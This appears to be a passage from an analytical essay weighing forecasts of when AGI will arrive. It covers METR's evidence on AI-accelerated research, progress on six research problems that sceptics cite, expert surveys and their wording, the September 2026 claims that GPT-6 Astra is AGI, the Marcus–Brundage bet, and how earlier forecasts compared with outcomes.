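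The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's study of it. In August, the most aggressive version of the project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why it was wrong. For the new forecast, they left the model unchanged and discarded the runs that did not match METR's estimate.

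The evidence also comes disproportionately from the kinds of work AI does best. Most tests in METR's index have clear goals and checkable results. Automated researchers that are good at such tasks could quickly raise scores on them but still fail to find a missing idea if finding it takes judgement about which questions matter. TasteVal found that models now choose experiments well within a given problem, but in the TASTE comparison they were no better than chance at picking the more promising research proposal. That result is the best reason to doubt a date as early as 2027, though models could improve at this too.

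### Six problems that scaling was not supposed to solve

Sceptics often argue that AGI is as far away as ever because language models have made no progress on six basic research problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. This claim is useful because people can test it one problem at a time.

The claim is most clearly wrong about **generalisation**. Sceptics used to ask whether a network trained on photographs of bananas would recognise a cartoon banana. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, correctly identified 89% of a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday things. A conventional network that did equally well on ordinary photographs identified 38%. Since then, models have mastered games designed to be unlike anything in their training and solved previously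 unsolved mathematical problems, though they still sometimes miss a small change to a familiar puzzle.

**Hierarchical planning** has improved greatly when the steps can be put into words. An agent that completes a programming task that would take a person a week has to divide it into parts and revise them, and Claude Fable 5.2 planned a whole business this way. Hierarchical planning works much less well when the lowest-level steps are physical. A model that can explain how to load a dishwasher can still fail to get a plate into the rack.

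**Reliability** has also risen, both on easy questions asked repeatedly and on long tasks. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks 80% of the time. The following spring, Claude Mythos Preview could do the same with three-hour tasks. Sceptics reply that important work often needs 99.999% reliability, and that each further step in reliability takes far more data. No published test comes close to showing that an agent is this reliable, so their objection still holds for work that nobody checks.

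**Data efficiency** has clearly improved within the context window, where a model can learn from one example, but training still takes far more words than a child hears.

**Learning from video** has advanced mostly outside language models. Experts had argued that predicting video pixel by pixel involves too many possibilities. Developers avoided this problem by compressing each frame and predicting the compressed version. In August 2025, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 could generate a scene that a user could walk around in for several minutes. Language models can now answer questions about video, but they are still poor at counting what they see.

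The sceptics are closest to being right about **continual learning**. Notes and summaries help a good deal, but training new facts into a model's weights still damages its recall of old ones.

So the claim of no progress is false for at least four of the six, although none is solved. The list also leaves out visual perception and judging whether an idea is worth pursuing, two of AI's clearest weaknesses in late 2026.

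### What the surveys asked

In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. The survey asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question did not ask when AGI would arrive, though newspapers often cited the result as proof that it was far off. Someone could have expected AGI within five years through a new method and still have answered "very unlikely". Respondents also had to decide what counted as a current approach, at a time when models that reason at length were coming into use.

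Surveys that ask for dates are just as sensitive to wording. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered one of two similar questions. Those asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked when machines could take over every *occupation* gave a 50% chance by 2116. Because occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap comes mostly from the wording.

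The newest large survey is from spring 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercial system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the people would.

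The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Combining the figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047.

This is a high standard, since a system could be an excellent lawyer and programmer and still fail because of a single occupation it couldn't do. But the AI Futures Project's standard of beating top experts at virtually everything is at least as high, and the project gives AI about a one in two chance of meeting it before 2028. The two groups therefore disagree about AI itself, not only about definitions. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because the survey closed in May, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's study of Anthropic.

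The panel forecasts what its own members will think, because nobody else can declare a vague scenario true or false. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows how easily such forecasts can mislead. An earlier report had presented 23% as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. After criticism, the institute restored the wording of the question. The average expert had expected 23% of the panel to say that the rapid scenario was the closest match. This differs from the probability of rapid progress because someone certain that progress would be slower could still expect a quarter of their colleagues to disagree.

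One of the spring questions also became outdated while people were answering it. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task that a model could complete with 80% success (its 80% horizon) took people 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts also thought a model would probably reach eight hours by 2030. GPT-6 Astra may already be close. Its 80% horizon would be about seven hours if the ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons is the same as GPT-5's.

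### Announcements that AGI had arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the briefing, Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote without qualification that AGI had arrived.

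Huang has a large financial interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold it the chips that trained Astra. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that Huang had also declared the arrival of AGI earlier in the year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. This is a good reason to ask for evidence, which Huang did not give, though it does not make the claim false.

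Reports differ on whether Brockman had a definition of AGI in mind. The Next Web says he used the one in OpenAI's charter, while the AGI Society found that neither man specified one. Brockman's interview with Stratechery fits the society's account better. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His first objection is weaker than it sounds, because a machine that could do everything a leading AI researcher can do, only faster, would meet most definitions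 of AGI. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less.

*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes another reply, in which economists argue that the arrival of AGI should raise real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, while companies want to borrow more to invest, and both push rates up. The lack of such a rise is reasonable evidence that investors did not believe Huang. It is weaker evidence that he was wrong, since investors can also misjudge a technology.

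The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. In one 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Other proposed tests are much harder for a chatbot to pass. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, and in Nils Nilsson's employment test, it must do the jobs people are paid for. The society also listed Astra's scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam.

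### The Marcus and Brundage test

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a bet with a stated threshold. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Brundage bet that AI would manage eight by the end of 2027. If it does, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges will decide. They may allow about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work for each task, but not ten completely separate systems.

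| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most able people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a Nobel-level discovery; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

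The judges have not ruled on any task yet. AI has done best at writing checkable proofs, which it now does for its own discoveries as well as other people's. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 also make a good case for the discovery task, though the judges would have to accept mathematics as equivalent to a Nobel subject. The ARC-AGI-3 games are only partial evidence for the video game task, because they are small and turn-based. No AI has written a book or screenplay that critics widely regard as prize-worthy. If AI fails at both of those tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage can win only if it succeeds at all eight others.

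Forrester rightly objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Hardly anyone could write a Pulitzer-level book and also make a Nobel-level discovery, and an ordinary adult would succeed at about four of the ten tasks. A system could therefore fail the test and still have general intelligence, although passing would be strong evidence of it. Passing would not establish humanlike ability with physical objects, because Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

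### How the forecasts fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
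| Longest task with 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| A famous unsolved mathematics problem solved by AI | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they predicted something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by December 2027.

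He gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. Scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a score of only 4% may be about to rise quickly.

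Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so it helps to check other forecasting records. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in another survey was mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The one large error was an underestimate of 20 points on a test of computer security. So some well-informed people had predicted the FrontierMath score, which Todd got wrong, at least a year ahead.

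Optimists also made many mistakes. *2025 in AI predictions* judges Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 to be mostly false. It also reports that one person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a famous prize problem that year. That forecast was off by about nine months, while the median researcher's was off by 28 years.

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory have been either more accurate or too high. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. An earlier analysis, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

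Most people on both sides were also too sure of themselves. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, many ranges were so narrow that no result could have fallen within more than half of the ranges given.

The AI Futures Project's forecast has moved by years, in both directions, within a year, and could easily move again. *AI 2027* described superhuman programming in 2027. In December 2025, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming about three to five years later than its previous model had. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August,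 but the large revision towards 2027 followed less than three months later. The project deserves credit for publishing its changes and for a scenario that, by its own estimate, events have followed at 70 to 90% of the predicted speed.

### How much weight expert opinion deserves

After errors this large, a median date for AGI is poor evidence of when it will arrive. The researchers who expected a famous mathematics problem to last until 2054 belong to the same profession as those who gave dates around 2050 for AGI. But subtracting 28 years from every date they give would be a mistake, because the spring 2026 survey's definition of AGI requires good performance in every office job, which is harder to achieve than a benchmark score, and forecasters have not underestimated AI's effects on the economy nearly as badly.

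There are also reasons to be cautious about relying only on the people who did best. Progress sped up during the 18 months Todd examined, so anyone who habitually predicted rapid progress would have scored well, whether or not they understood the reasons. Company leaders also need investors to believe them. Their recent record is a good reason to take an early date seriously, but it does not establish that they can predict the next 18 months.

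Experts have been more reliable about what current systems can't do than about how long those limits will last. LeCun was right that the language models of 2022 understood the physical world badly, but wrong that no amount of text could teach them that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. Sceptics said that models could not learn on the job, and this is still true. An expert's description of a current weakness is therefore quite informative if it names the models and the date, but a claim that the weakness is permanent needs a separate argument.

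The forecasts for 2027 and those for around 2050 both remain possible. Which is more likely depends mostly on whether AI is accelerating its own development, and the main evidence for that is one partly censored study of one company. A similar study of a second company, with the evidence published, would be more useful than another survey.
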